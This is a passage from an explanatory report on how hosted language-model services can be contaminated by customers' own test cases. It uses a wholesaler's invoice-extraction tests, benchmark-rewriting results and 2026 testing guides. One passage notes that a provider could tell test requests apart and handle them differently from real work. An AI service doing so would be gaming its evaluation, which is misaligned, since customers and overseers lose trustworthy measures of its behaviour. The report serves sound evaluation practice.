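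- Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewriting.
- Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which training on the originals makes no difference to the result.

A good method would score close to 1 on both. These are some of the results for MMLU, the general knowledge test, after one pass of training on the questions mixed with other material:

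| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Synonyms for some words | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Six kinds of rewriting combined | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| New questions that test recall of related facts | 0.66 | 0.97 |

Replacing words with synonyms hardly helped. None of the 16 methods meant to preserve a question's meaning did significantly better than no rewriting on every benchmark where the researchers tried it. The four methods that changed the meaning did better on both benchmarks they were tried on, but the new questions no longer measured quite the same thing. Heavy rewriting could also make the original answer wrong, as happened when "At what age can you vote?" became a question about voting in the United States.

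For the wholesaler, rotating a scan slightly is like replacing a word with a synonym. Changing the amounts alters the test case more, but the supplier's layout stays the same, so a service fitted to that layout will still do well. If the wholesaler used such variants as its sealed draw, exposure would raise both scores and the gap between them would look small.

Building test cases from recent documents also protects them, since a model can't have trained on a document before it existed. *CoreEval* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) updates old test sentences with recent news. A program picks out the people, places and other names in a sentence and searches a database of world events for news about them, using only events after the release of the newest openly available model in the study. A language model then rewrites the sentence around the news, and an automated check looks for wrong facts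 and labels.

Five researchers reviewed samples of the new sentences and judged 94% to 97% of them accurate, depending on the dataset. That is good for an automatic method, but a set of 400 would still contain 12 to 24 bad cases, about as many as the 16 invoices that accounted for the wholesaler's whole rise from 92% to 96%. Commercial models scored 5.42% lower on the updated data, and open models scored 3.62% lower. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models had trained on the old sentences, though they acknowledge that the new text may be harder in tests of emotion and opinion.

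A recent date protects a test case only briefly when a service keeps retraining. An invoice issued in March can't have influenced February's training, but it can influence April's if somebody sends it to the service in March. A new invoice may also be nearly identical to an old one. A landlord's April invoice may differ from the March one only in its date and number, so a service that memorised March's could get most of April's right. To reduce this problem, the wholesaler could shuffle suppliers instead of invoices and keep each supplier entirely in the core or entirely in the sealed draws, though this would widen the margins.

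### What the 2026 guidance recommends

Recent guides to testing language-model software recommend fixed suites, but they don't allow for a service that learns from the tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, from January 2026, proposes a frozen suite of important tasks and past failures. A company runs the suite whenever the model, the prompts or the reference documents change, and reruns selected tests on the live system from time to time. Testing mainly after changes limits how often the service is exposed to the tests, though the paper doesn't recommend it for that reason.

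The same paper notes that guidance for medical AI requires developers to keep training and test data apart, but it doesn't consider whether sending a test to a hosted model could mix them. It also warns that fixed collections of hostile prompts go stale and need new material. It attributes this to changes in models and their uses, rather than to the possibility that a model may have trained on the prompts. The framework is a proposal without thresholds, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has evaluated it across several organisations.

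*Test Before You Deploy*, from April 2026, adds a compatibility gate, which requires a new version to reach a minimum score for each kind of risk before a company adopts it. In the paper's example, code that works with a database must pass more than 95% of its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and no code may fail a security check. The advantage of separate minimums is that a good average can't make up for a security failure.

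A gate works only if the company can refuse the update. If the provider replaces the model without notice, the company can only react to a failure, for example by changing the prompt or switching to another service. The paper also doesn't cover the possibility that a new version might pass because its training data included the gate's tests.

The researchers tried their approach on Claude models with 25 prompts, running each three to five times. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test the next. The researchers suspected a silent change to the service, but ordinary variation between answers could also have caused the failure. They used Claude's website, so if they were on personal plans that allowed training, their test prompts could have entered Anthropic's training data.

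Badagi, Sen and colleagues at the consultancy Thoughtworks recommend the most intensive schedule in *AI Assurance* (May 2026). They advise running the full set of prompt tests at least once a day and investigating when a score falls by more than 5% in seven days. This rule doesn't cover rises, so it would not flag the wholesaler's climb from 92% to 96%. They also advise running the same input several times to measure consistency. Running each input five times a night would increase the wholesaler's requests from 146,000 to 730,000 a year.

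Badagi and colleagues recommend turning every serious failure in real use into a new test, which would gradually fill the suite with cases the provider may already have received. Their monitoring plan doesn't account for this. But they also recommend that people regularly review a representative sample of all outputs, regardless of the automatic scores. That review could reveal a decline that the suite misses because the service has overfitted to it.

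### Pinned versions and their expiry

Pinning a version keeps the model fixed until the provider retires it, which Badagi and colleagues say happens within 12 to 18 months of general release. Until then, the wholesaler can run a small core of test cases to catch server faults and save most of its sealed invoices for the move to a new version. It should also keep checking for changes, because a version number in a model's name doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same. In January 2026, Together AI, a company that hosts models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a newer and larger model. Chauvin and colleagues detected the change in their monitoring, then matched it to the company's public changelog.

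The core is a poor test of the new version because the provider may have trained that version on the requests sent to the pinned one. Sealed invoices don't have this problem. The wholesaler could send three months' worth of them (1,200 invoices) to both versions on the same night. If the new version broke 4% of the answers and repaired 3%, the net loss of one point would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

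The wholesaler should do this several months before the old version's shutdown date. A compatibility gate can delay an update only until then, and the wholesaler may need the time to adjust its prompts or find another provider.

### Keeping answers and test cases out of training

If the customer grades the tests on its own computer, the provider sees the scans but not the expected answers. For structured output such as the wholesaler's four values, Badagi and colleagues recommend simple automatic comparisons, which don't need a second model. Staff can undo this protection by attaching a failed test and its correct answer to a complaint to the provider. Reporting the fault with a different invoice that shows the same problem would be safer.

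A canary string is a long, unusual sequence of characters that test authors put in their files. A provider can search its training data for the string and remove everything that contains it. The method takes little effort, but it works only if the provider knows about the string and searches for it before other processing strips it out.

This is harder with invoices because each test is an image. A string hidden in the file's properties may disappear when the service converts the scan. Printing the string on the page changes the test. If the provider doesn't filter it out, the service could also learn to associate the string with the suite's answers, much like the old "received" stamp. A better option would be to attach a label to the request itself or to send tests from a separate account that the provider excludes from training. But then the provider can tell which requests are tests and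 could handle them differently from real work, so the wholesaler still needs its traffic sample.

Filtering out marked files may also come too late. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing exact test questions can leave behind paraphrases, pieces of solutions and synthetic data made from them. If a provider had already used invoice 217 to generate fifty artificial invoices for training, deleting the original would leave the fifty in place, probably without the marker.

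### What only the provider can do

Opt-outs and zero retention can keep one customer's tests out of the log. A provider could also run an isolated copy of the current model that saves no requests for training, and let customers send their test suites there. The wholesaler could then run its core tests every night without exposing them to training.

The wholesaler would have to trust that the copy matched the live service and saved nothing. An isolated copy also wouldn't reveal faults in the live servers, such as the misrouting that affected Claude in 2025, so a few tests should still go to the live service. If the provider could see customers' scores on the copy and used them to choose releases, the suite could still lose its value through selection. The provider could avoid this by giving the results only to the customer.

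A provider could also announce each retraining and say which version answered each request, so that customers would know when to run their test suites. According to *Test Before You Deploy*, providers of hosted language models rarely disclose this much.

Most usefully, a provider could measure the effect of customers' test requests directly by training two checkpoints from the same log, one with those requests and one without, and comparing them on exposed cases, sealed cases and untested areas. Repeating the training a few times would show how much checkpoints differ by chance. A customer can't run this experiment on the live service, because it requires the provider's log and control over training.
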